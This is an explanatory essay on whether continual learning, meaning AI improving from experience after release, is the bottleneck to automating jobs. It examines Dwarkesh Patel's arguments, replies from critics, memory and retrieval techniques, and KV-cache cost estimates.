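# Continual learning as a bottleneck to automating jobs with AI

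## How AI models learn, and what it means to call a problem the bottleneck

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience after its release, without losing abilities it already had. People do this throughout their working lives, but the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants mostly do not. A developer trains a model, releases it, and leaves the numbers that determine its behaviour unchanged until the next version. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this gap is a main reason why AI has not taken over more office work, and some prominent researchers have since agreed with him. Others think that long documents and written notes can fill the gap, or that other weaknesses hold AI back just as much. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using the terms "continual learning" and "bottleneck" in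 several senses.

### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During pretraining, a program feeds the network text from websites, books and computer code, split into short pieces called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text.

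A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a narrower set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, without being given an example answer. Scores may come from people's preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley who works on continual learning, said this sequence had grown from three stages a few years ago into a patchwork of many. Developers also increasingly look to the later stages for progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific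 review.

Then the developer saves the weights and serves the same copy to everyone. The AI news outlet Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a user who praises or corrects the model in a chat does not change the weights. One advantage is that hostile users can't easily teach the model to be racist, as they could if every remark changed it. Safety testers also benefit, because they can examine a model that stays the same and their results hold until the next update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

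Some narrow AI models are updated often. The coding company Cursor, for example, updates its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, several times a day. But in early 2026 Lawfare, a site on law and security, found that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

### Three places to keep a correction

Suppose an accounts clerk tells an AI assistant that the firm books contractors' train fares under project costs, not travel. What happens to this sentence?

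At first the correction is in the context window, the text, images and tool results that the model can take into account at one time. The model can use it in every later answer in the session. The model's weights don't change; it computes with more input and stores intermediate results for each token in a working memory called the KV cache. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works immediately, and one sentence may be enough. But the context is lost when the session ends, so the next morning the assistant books the fare under travel again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

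The assistant can also write the rule to a file or database outside the model. Before a later session, software loads the file into the context window or searches it for lines that fit the task. Chatbot memory features work this way, as do the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents (models that act over many steps with tools). The correction now lasts beyond the session, but several steps can go wrong. Someone or something has to decide that the rule is worth saving, the search has to find it even when an invoice mentions "rail" instead of "train", and the model has to apply it correctly. The rule also takes up room in the context window each time it is loaded.

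To put the rule into the weights, a developer trains the model further on examples, perhaps twenty correctly booked invoices. Afterwards the model can book the fare correctly with no reminder in its input. But the same weights produce everything else the model does, so training on those invoices might also lead it to book employees' fares under project costs. If all customers share one set of weights, one firm's rule also affects the model's work for firms that do the opposite. A developer can avoid this with separate weight changes for each customer, though the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that frequent or user-specific updates are expensive and technically awkward.

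### Forgetting and sample efficiency

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because many abilities share the same weights, so a training step that reduces error on a new task can increase error on an old one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes the loss as quick and drastic. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures it as the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between just after the model trained on each one and the end of the whole sequence of tasks. If a model scores 80% on task A just after training on it, and 55% after training on task B, the result is −25 percentage points.

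Keeping a model's weights fixed does not fully prevent forgetting. In the same paper's experiments, a method that only rewrites a model's instructions raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the next stage, on biology. Models can also fail in the opposite way, by retaining a fact that has since changed, which the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing."

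How serious forgetting is in today's large models is disputed. Transformer reports that it is still as inevitable as before, and that larger models may even suffer more from it. Lampinen thinks that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced it. Lampinen argues that developers already train their models in a series of very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. This is a good argument about training that a developer plans and supervises, choosing what data to mix in, but it is weaker for a stream of corrections from one office, where nobody has prepared the data. How well methods for reducing forgetting work has to be determined by experiment.

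Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from a given amount of data or experience. A system that forgets nothing could still have poor sample efficiency and need a thousand examples to learn what a colleague learns from two. Asawa gives the example of a new data engineer who on the first day has to explore a large, unfamiliar database before answering any question, but by the tenth question knows how the tables fit together. During training, developers can often make up for poor sample efficiency by using more data. This is harder in a workplace, where a firm closes its annual accounts once a year and a clerk will not explain the same rule hundreds of times. Lampinen sees the weakness of current models mainly in their sample efficiency. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, but language models do not learn a wholly new domain as efficiently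 as one might hope, despite having trained on a huge number of earlier tasks.

### What counts as continual learning

The broadest definitions of continual learning count any update during use, wherever it is stored. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe a system by an internal state *z* and draw its response to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same input always gives the same distribution of responses. If experience changes *z*, the system is a continual learner, at the level of its context, an external store or its parameters (mostly the weights). The definition excludes new model releases and one-off fine-tuning at a user's request, because the system does not adapt by itself in either case. Updates to context are of limited use for work that lasts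 months, because they end with the session. A stricter version of the broad definition therefore requires updates that persist, in notes or in weights.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines continual learning much more strictly. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he reserves "real" continual learning for systems that permanently change their weights, such as the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. His reason is that information differs from knowledge, so a system can record what is going on and still fail to form new ways of thinking about it. He writes that no set of scratchpads would give a 15-year-old what twenty years of growing into an expert would. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) also focuses on the weights. It acknowledges that looking things up and prompting can change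 how a system behaves, but still regards such a system as static after release.

Asawa instead defines continual learning by performance. In a talk, he called it "sample-efficient online learning that's stable over long horizons", where "online" means that the learning happens during use. Notes in a text file would meet this standard if they worked well enough, but a nightly weight update that needed a million examples would not. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) follows the same approach and allows any combination of model and learning mechanism, although all the systems it tested kept their weights fixed and so were incapable of continual learning by Byrnes's definition.

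In the comments below Byrnes's essay, a reader asked whether an assistant is learning continually if it stores a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up whenever the user asks. Byrnes replied that this was certainly not what he meant by "real" continual learning, but added, "Call it whatever you want." The two agreed on what the assistant could do but disagreed about how far written knowledge can take the place of changes in the learner. That question remains however continual learning is defined, and experiments can address it.

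For job automation, the most useful definition of continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities, whether the change is in the model's weights or elsewhere. Under this definition, claims about weights in particular need a separate argument. Continual learning may still not be a single ability. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods and found that those that steadily accumulated new skills were poor at replacing outdated facts.

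### Three claims in one word

Calling continual learning "the key bottleneck" may mean that it is necessary, so AI will never do the job without it, however good everything else becomes. It may mean that the lack of continual learning is the binding constraint, the limit whose removal would raise output most today if the other limits stayed in place. Or it may mean that continual learning is the hardest problem, the one that will remain unsolved after engineers have solved the rest.

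These claims are independent. An office needs electricity, but electricity rarely limits what the office produces. A missing password can be the binding constraint for a whole day, even though a phone call would solve it. A robot hand as skilful as a human one is very hard to build, but automating bookkeeping doesn't require one.

People who disagree about continual learning are often addressing different claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, disputes that it is necessary, arguing that models at roughly their current level would still have a transformational impact without it. Lampinen also doubts that any particular goal requires it, since models have apparently reached new mathematical insights while learning less efficiently than mathematicians. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, he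 was talking about how hard it is to solve, and it could still have been the bottleneck at the time. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer nearly the opposite about its difficulty. A system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary experience, work out which problem it faces, and add the new information without overwriting the old, and nobody has yet shown this.

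It also matters whether the goal is to automate tasks or jobs. A task, such as answering one question from a company database, has a beginning, an end and a result that someone can judge. A job is a collection of tasks over months or years, and it also involves deciding which tasks matter, dealing with colleagues and remembering how things went last time. In Asawa's example, the company reorganises its database halfway through, and the engineer has to work out which old habits still work. Most AI tests present each problem independently of earlier ones, so they measure performance on tasks. A job also doesn't disappear when software takes over most of its tasks, since one person may do the rest, perhaps for more clients than before.

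A task whose instructions fit into the context window requires no lasting learning, but a job that runs for a year requires some lasting change, even if that is only a well-kept set of files. The claim that automating whole jobs requires continual learning is therefore almost self-evident on the broad definition, but on the weights-only definition it is a bold claim that needs evidence.

### Why there may be no single bottleneck

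An invented example shows how several weaknesses combine. Suppose an AI system completes a typical assignment only if it avoids careless errors (reliability, 0.9), operates the necessary software (computer use, 0.5) and knows how the employer does things (job-specific knowledge, 0.5). If these probabilities are independent, the success rate is their product, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Fixing a weakness means raising its probability to 1.

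| What someone fixes | Rate of success | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5% | – |
| Reliability | 25% | 2.5 |
| Computer use | 45% | 22.5 |
| Job-specific knowledge | 45% | 22.5 |
| Reliability and one of the others | 50% | 27.5 |
| Computer use and job-specific knowledge | 90% | 67.5 |

Reliability is clearly not the bottleneck here. Computer use and job-specific knowledge limit the success rate equally, and it makes little sense to ask how much of the shortfall each causes, because the gain from improving one depends on whether the other has been fixed. Better knowledge adds 22.5 percentage points if it comes first and 45 if computer use already works. Suppose the employer will hand over the job only once the success rate reaches 80%. Either improvement alone doubles the rate but doesn't change the employer's decision, so an observer might wrongly conclude that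 neither matters. With more factors, it is even harder to single out a bottleneck. Five factors of 0.8 give a success rate of 33%, and perfecting any one of them raises it only to 41%.

The product model can mislead, most obviously when a person does the part the AI is weak at. If the clerk does the clicking, computer use no longer limits success, and the rate rises to 45% without any progress in AI, though it takes up the clerk's time. The model can also mislead when a person supervises the AI. Suppose an assignment takes a person 60 minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes 6, and the person notices and redoes every failure. At a success rate of 22.5%, the average time is 6 + 0.775 × 60 = 52.5 minutes, so even the weak system saves a little time. At 45% the average is 39 minutes, and at 90% it is 12. Each improvement in the success rate reduces the average time, with no threshold to reach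 first.

Failures may also overlap. If the assignments that involve unfamiliar software are the same ones that require inside knowledge, the system fails on that half for both reasons. Its success rate is then 45%, and fixing only one of the weaknesses does not raise it.

Finally, the factors can affect one another and change over time. A system that learned from its own mistakes might get better at using the firm's software and make fewer careless errors, so continual learning would raise all three numbers. But a good briefing document could raise job-specific knowledge on the first day, with no learning afterwards. The case for continual learning is about how the figure of 0.5, which describes a single moment, changes over the following six months.

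## The argument that AI must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made his case mainly in two essays, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), from June 2025, and *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Patel means something like a system that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Neither essay presents a formal argument, but together they contain four premises and a conclusion:

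1. People are useful workers mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models do not improve in this way. A user cannot give a model high-level feedback and get better work from then on.
3. A job consists of many small tasks that require judgement and local knowledge. They differ between firms, between workers and from one day to the next.
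4. Developers cannot train a model for all these tasks in advance, and building separate training for each one would cost more than it is worth.
5. Therefore an AI that can do many of the subtasks in a job still cannot replace the employee.

Patel observed that the models in 2025 products did not keep what users taught them, which any user could check. He also observed that jobs contain local tasks, but he did not measure how much of the work they make up. It is conjecture that learning matters more than intelligence and that training in advance could never cover enough of a job.

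### A hundred hours of podcast production

Patel's direct evidence comes from his own business. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast's post-production. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips to post on Twitter and help him write essays one passage at a time. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so language models should be good at them. Patel rated the models "5/10", which he thought was impressive, but he still hired a person to do the transcripts because he could not get a model to learn his preferences. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each session, did not come close to producing the improvement he saw in employees. His editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked,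 without anyone designing training exercises for them.

When Patel used a model to help write an essay, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model his version. It then began to make good suggestions for the next one. The model could evidently learn his style from corrections, but it had no way to keep what it had learned after the session ended.

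This is one user's rating of the tools he used, and it concerns models such as Claude 4 Opus, so it is weak evidence about later ones. It also does not separate the models' initial ability from their failure to improve. A fairer test would compare a new editor and a model on the same work, on the first day and again after six months. Patel thought the models might start out better than an average person at many tasks.

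Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of this was a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have got more out of the tools. If a few paragraphs are enough to show a model his style, Patel could collect examples of his corrections and load them at the start of every session. He could also train a LoRA, a small set of added weights that adjusts a model without changing its original weights. Mowshowitz had not tried these fixes on Patel's tasks.

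This reply is convincing for writing style, because Patel's own sessions show that a few corrections in the context window work. It is less convincing for an experienced editor's knowledge, such as why one clip attracted viewers and another did not. Someone has to notice a lesson before anyone can save it, and in Mowshowitz's version that is still mostly Patel's job.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast problem. He thought an AI could perhaps run the training itself, and that companies just hadn't made this into an easy-to-use feature. He also disputed Patel's view that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. People at work can tell from a colleague's reaction or from the result whether something went well, and they adjust. Greenblatt argued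 that reinforcement learning could work the same way, although current AIs judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He considered these differences of degree and said AIs were improving at both. Patel had already considered a model that turns feedback into practice problems for itself, but thought this sounded "really hard".

Neither Greenblatt nor Patel reports a trial. But if Greenblatt is right, training the model on Patel's corrections would itself be a form of continual learning, provided the model kept its other abilities. He and Patel therefore disagree mostly about how difficult the problem is. Greenblatt accepted that a lack of learning might well be what limited the podcast tasks, but he thought most useful tasks had some other main obstacle.

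Patel generalized from his experience, estimating that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped completely. He was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had said on the podcast that even if progress stopped, people should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years because data on them is easy enough to collect. Patel agreed that AI would take over many tasks, but not that this would make it a substitute for an employee. He gave no calculation for the 25%, and nobody can test it while progress continues. Losing even 20% of white-collar employment would be an enormous change, so the estimate is compatible with Mowshowitz's view that models at their 2025 level could transform the economy.

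### The saxophone

Patel's best-known argument is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. The teacher can improve the notes after every failure, but no student will ever play well at the first attempt. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position, since they can pass on only written instructions.

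He is surely right about saxophones, but the claim that office work is similar needs evidence. The students in the analogy are complete beginners, whereas a language model has had extensive training before its first assignment. For some jobs, a closer comparison would be a professional saxophonist who replaces a colleague in a band and is helped immediately by notes on the score about the tempo the bandleader likes. Text conveys preferences, facts and rules well, but it conveys skills that nobody can put into words poorly, so how far the analogy applies depends on how much of a job consists of such skills.

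Mowshowitz doubts the analogy even for difficult skills. A model can read far more than a student can, write programs to help itself, and restart from the same state as often as the user likes. He is confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. But a programmer would have to put in that work for this one skill, and Patel's point is that employers do not have to do this for people.

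*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, an AI system that resembles the row of students because it passes knowledge from one agent to the next. Its predecessor, Glia, used a single agent to research and design computer systems. That agent had to stop once its context window was full, and well before then it began to lose track of why it had tried things. Engram's developers report that it did better on the same problems than every earlier method based on language models, including Glia. A sequence of agents can therefore build on what earlier ones found, at least in this field. However, the comparison is only with other AI methods, and text and code can describe the design of a computer system much better than how to play an instrument.

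### The macrophage and the cost of local skills

In the December essay, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why employers value people, who can learn such a task from an explanation and some practice. It is not worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Patel wrote that workers do a hundred things a day that require this kind of local knowledge, so nobody can automate "even a single job" with a fixed set of skills.

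Patel does not doubt that the training in the macrophage example would work. He objects to its cost, so his objection weakens if AI makes the training cheaper to build. A reader's comment below *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes how this might happen. A large group of agents could talk to customers, find out which skills are missing, build practice environments and train in them. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, the group could still learn faster. The commenter admits that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. A similar problem arises on a small scale if only one laboratory prepares slides in an unusual way, because extra copies of the model do not produce more slides to learn from.

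The claim about "even a single job" is also much stronger than one story can support. Mowshowitz suspects that most hours of white-collar work are routine and don't depend on accumulated subtle knowledge. He calls Patel an exceptional performer whose work is probably harder to automate than most. Matt Reardon, another critic he quotes, says Patel makes the common mistake of thinking that the work closest to oneself is harder to automate than average. Neither side cites a survey of how much local knowledge different jobs require, though one would help.

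People are also expensive to train, as Mowshowitz points out. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and in many jobs a new employee takes years to earn back the cost of training. If firms put comparable effort into a specialised model, they might get much better results than Patel got in a hundred hours. However, much of a doctor's education is useful in any hospital, so it roughly corresponds to the training a model receives before release. Patel is concerned with what the doctor learns afterwards about how a particular hospital works.

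### What the laboratories' spending implies

The December essay adds an argument based on what AI companies spend money on. They pay a whole industry of suppliers to build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice versions of real work in which a model learns, for example, to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this spending is pointless, because they could pick up Excel when they need it, as people do, and that if they won't, AGI is not close. He takes the spending as a sign that the companies expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

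Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars that companies spend on doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. Millidge compares this to expert systems, an older kind of AI for which specialists supplied their knowledge directly, and takes it as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning. Patel finds the same pattern in robotics. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so he considers the hardware good enough for many jobs. Yet he says developers still have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

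The obvious reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Suppose that training environments for a spreadsheet program cost $2 million, and that without them 50,000 firms would each spend $100 while the model learns the program on the job. Learning on the job would cost $5 million in total, so training in advance is better even if the model is an excellent learner. The spending on Excel is therefore poor evidence that models cannot learn on the job. But a $10,000 training pipeline makes no sense for the biologist's slides if only one laboratory needs the skill and could teach it for $100.

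Patel accepts this reply for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. His answer is reasonable, but it rests on his premise about local tasks and no longer on what the companies spend. His second argument avoids this problem and addresses people who expect companies to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers work out how to make models learn. Patel asks why companies train models to make PowerPoint slides as a consultant would, since an automated researcher does not need that skill. One answer is that they want to sell AI to consultants now, whatever they expect to happen in research later.

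In February 2026 Patel put the question to Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that Anthropic does not build training environments to teach a model every possible skill, and he compared the environments to the text used in pretraining. GPT-1, an early language model, trained on a narrow collection of stories, and what it learned carried over poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough estimate of the next price. Amodei expects a wide enough range of practice tasks to have the same effect.

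On this account, a company might buy an Excel environment because it believes that models can become general learners. This greatly weakens Patel's inference, since we would expect the same spending under either view, but it does not show that Amodei is right about how far the training will carry over. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz argues more bluntly that companies build environments because this clearly works, while learning on the fly does not. He adds that even if such learning worked, the model "resets every two months", so a company would also need a way to carry over what the old model had learned. Mowshowitz thus rejects Patel's inference but agrees with him that learning on the fly did not work at the time.

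### Experience without expertise

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts, makes a related argument about AI research. Human researchers read and write proposals, code, critiques and papers, and they get better at each step over the years by learning from successes, failures and advice. AI agents already help with most of these activities, and all the copies together gather research experience much faster than any person. Yet they are still not as good at carrying out a whole research project as a capable human with years of practice. The series extends the argument to most open-ended jobs that people can do remotely.

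This adds to Patel's case by ruling out a lack of experience as the explanation. Something must prevent the agents from turning the experience they have into expertise. It might be the lack of a lasting memory, but it might also be poor judgement. An agent that cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one will learn little from running a thousand, even if it remembers them all. The copies also don't share most of what happens to them. Engram's results suggest that passing on knowledge helps, but they don't show how much of the gap to human researchers it would close. The series says that major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in continual learning, and that the instruction files coding agents use are already an early form of it.

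### From missing feature to wasted data

In 2025 Patel wrote mostly as a dissatisfied customer whose assistant did not improve, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he argues that AI companies are wasting their best training data. A model encounters what goes on inside organisations, what people want from it and which mistakes it makes only after release. According to Patel, 30–50% of a company's computing power goes into answering users, and this work does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies but has never been allowed to do an internship.

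People's use of a model produces information that its developer did not have. Patel conjectures that this is the most valuable information, but he does not compare it with other training data. Some companies already use such data. Cursor's Tab model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them: which edits people accept. Patel had seen no model that learned different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions do not provide enough data for current training methods.

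The new argument therefore supports two kinds of learning. A mistake that a model makes in thousands of offices is worth correcting once, in the weights that all customers share. The way one laboratory prepares its slides is of no use to other customers, so the model has to store it separately. Separate weights are expensive, Patel writes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), partly because a computer runs a set of weights efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. A large company could produce enough traffic for its own version of a model, but the same computation might cost a hundred times as much for a single user. The biologist's laboratory might therefore be the last to benefit, even if all the data were used.

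Patel had also become more optimistic about solutions. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. A year later he listed several ideas he thought should work, including on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to respond as if a long session were still in its context. He still did not believe that an AI could do a whole job as competently as a person from written notes alone, and he repeated the saxophone analogy in August.

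He changed his mind more clearly about what would happen once models learn from their work. In December 2025 he expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little new. He also expected competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly. In August 2026 he predicted instead that the company with the best model would pull further ahead, since it would attract more difficult work and learn more from it. Customers would also find it harder to leave, because switching models would be like firing an employee who had spent months learning about the firm.

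## Whether long context and written notes can replace learning in the weights

Patel doubts that an AI could do a whole job from written notes, but in their February 2026 interview Amodei said that two things AI companies already do "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". The first is pretraining and reinforcement learning on a very wide range of material, which gives a model broader knowledge than any employee has. The second is in-context learning, which he described as similar to human learning on the job but a little weaker and shorter-lived. He estimated that he would need days or weeks to read the million words a long context window can hold.

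Amodei was not certain of this. He said there might be gaps and that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job. He was more confident that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

Amodei's main evidence is from programming. He said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it doesn't know their code or hasn't worked at the company for a year. This is the impression of someone who sells the product, but Patel did not dispute it. He answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of past work, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because if reading the code is enough, the code already contains what a new engineer spends six months learning.

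For other jobs, a lot depends on how much of what employees know is written down, or could be. Patel gave the example of the knowledge his video editors have after six months. Amodei replied that an AI could gather this information itself by looking at earlier interviews, reading the reactions on Twitter, studying the history of edits and asking Patel and his staff questions. The AI would first have to be much better at using a computer.

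### Three other proposals

In August 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further than Amodei, arguing in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI progress is on. He thought language models need better systems around them and don't have to learn the way people do. He expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI. He called the problem the ultimate "algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle researchers find hard to resist whether or not it is important. A reader of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, suggested in a comment that Lambert and Patel were discussing different things, since Patel meant changes to the weights and Lambert's "memory" was closer to in-context learning.

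*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a proposal from early 2026, gives more detail on how notes could replace learning in the weights. After each task, the model writes short memories, such as the fact that a company prefers German, and keeps them permanently in its context window. It also writes detailed documentation, which is stored on disk until a later task requires it. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the memories and condenses them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, the space would last 500 days.

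According to the proposal, current models are not very good at writing useful notes. To do so, a model has to distinguish what it knows from its weights from what it has just read, and predict how a fresh copy will use the note. The proposed solution is to train models in this skill. One copy does a task and writes notes, then a fresh copy attempts other tasks with those notes, some similar and some unrelated. The reward is the combined score minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks should teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author had not tested this training method.

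A commenter on the proposal suggested training the weights as well, but in planned stages. A legal AI company could fine-tune a general model for legal work and then for the law of each country. A large law firm and its departments could train their own versions further. The models would get the remaining information from long context and retrieval. The commenter thinks few companies do this because general models improve so fast that it is hardly worth the trouble. The start-up Engram (not the research system of the same name) is attempting something similar. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, it aims to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, giving the model as much knowledge of the company as an employee of several years has. Staged training could suit large firms with enough data and money, but it would not help when a clerk makes a correction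 that the model needs to apply the next day.

### How current products keep information

Suppose the clerk who corrected the assistant about train fares works with it for a whole day, and by the afternoon the session has almost filled the context window. The software then has the model summarize the session and replaces the old text with the summary, a process developers call compaction. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how compaction reduces hours of work to a few thousand tokens while trying to preserve key decisions, changes to files and unfinished tasks. Reducing 200,000 tokens to 4,000 removes 98% of the text, and the model has to select what to keep before the clerk makes the next request.

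Summaries often omit the reasons for a decision. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel complained that Claude Code would often reverse an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had run into the same problem, but wrote on thezvi that he could think of some obvious fixes. For instance, the model could write the reason next to the line of code and find it there in the next session. This works if someone recognises at the time that the reason will matter. Keeping the full record on disk is safer, but the model then has to realise it should look there.

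The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude turn past conversations into a profile of the user. The software loads this profile at the start of every session, like a coding agent's instruction file (usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md), so the model doesn't depend on a search to find it. But a short profile leaves out most of what happened, and models sometimes use a note where it doesn't belong. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

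For larger collections, many products use retrieval. In a common version, software splits the firm's documents into passages and computes a list of numbers to represent the meaning of each one. When the clerk asks a question, the software computes a list for the question too and copies the passages with the most similar lists into the context window, so the model sees only those passages. If a rule and its exception are in different documents, the search may return only the rule.

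The model can also direct the search itself. In a recursive language model, the text is stored outside the context window as a variable in a Python program, and the model writes code to search it or calls copies of itself to read parts of it. According to a commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* who summarised the paper on this method, it greatly improved results on long texts, even some that would have fitted into the window. With GPT-5, the median cost stayed about the same, but the runs took several times as long.

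Skill files store procedures. A folder might contain instructions for closing the monthly accounts, a template and a small program that checks the totals. The model opens a folder only when a task requires it, so a large collection takes up little of the context window. But a skill file leaves out whatever its writer could not explain. An experienced clerk may be able to tell at a glance that an invoice is wrong, but the file can list only the signs the clerk can name.

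Some researchers now train models to manage their own context. With a method called Context-Folding, an agent starts a separate branch for each subtask and keeps only a short summary of it afterwards. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that this makes the active context about ten times smaller. The agent loses the intermediate steps, which it may need if a mistake in one of them shows up later.

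### How much memory six months of work would take

All these methods are meant to save space in the context window. They would matter less if the window could hold a record of an employee's first six months, so it is worth calculating how much memory that would take.

Six months is about 125 working days, or 1,000 hours. If the employee reads, hears and writes 2,000 words an hour, this comes to 2 million words. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the record is about 2.7 million tokens long.

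For each token, the model stores keys and values in its KV cache. These are lists of numbers that the model uses to find and read earlier information when it processes later tokens. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers at two bytes per number. That is 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, which matches the 320 KB per token that Patel gives in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. At that rate, the cache for six months of text would take up almost 0.9 terabytes. Llama 3 could not use a context that long, so this only illustrates the memory required.

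A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives figures for estimating the cost. A terabyte fills the fast memory of about 3.5 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each chip can read 8 terabytes per second and costs about $3.40 an hour. A standard model reads the whole cache for every token it writes. The table applies these figures to three records of the same 1,000 hours. The second record assumes the employee reads continuously at 250 words a minute, and the third uses Patel's estimate that an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

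| Record of 1,000 hours | Tokens | KV cache | Chips to hold it | Cost of reading it while writing a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2,000 words an hour | 2.7 million | 0.86 TB | 3 | $100 |
| Text, 15,000 words an hour | 20 million | 6.4 TB | 22 | $760 |
| Screen video | 1 billion | 320 TB | 1,120 | $38,000 |

For text, memory is not a serious obstacle. Three chips would cost about $80 for an eight-hour day, which is less than most office workers earn. This excludes the cost of first processing the record, which in a standard model grows with the square of the record's length. For video, the memory would cost far more than the employee's pay. An AI that learns a job by watching a screen therefore can't keep everything it sees, and has to select what to keep or compress it.

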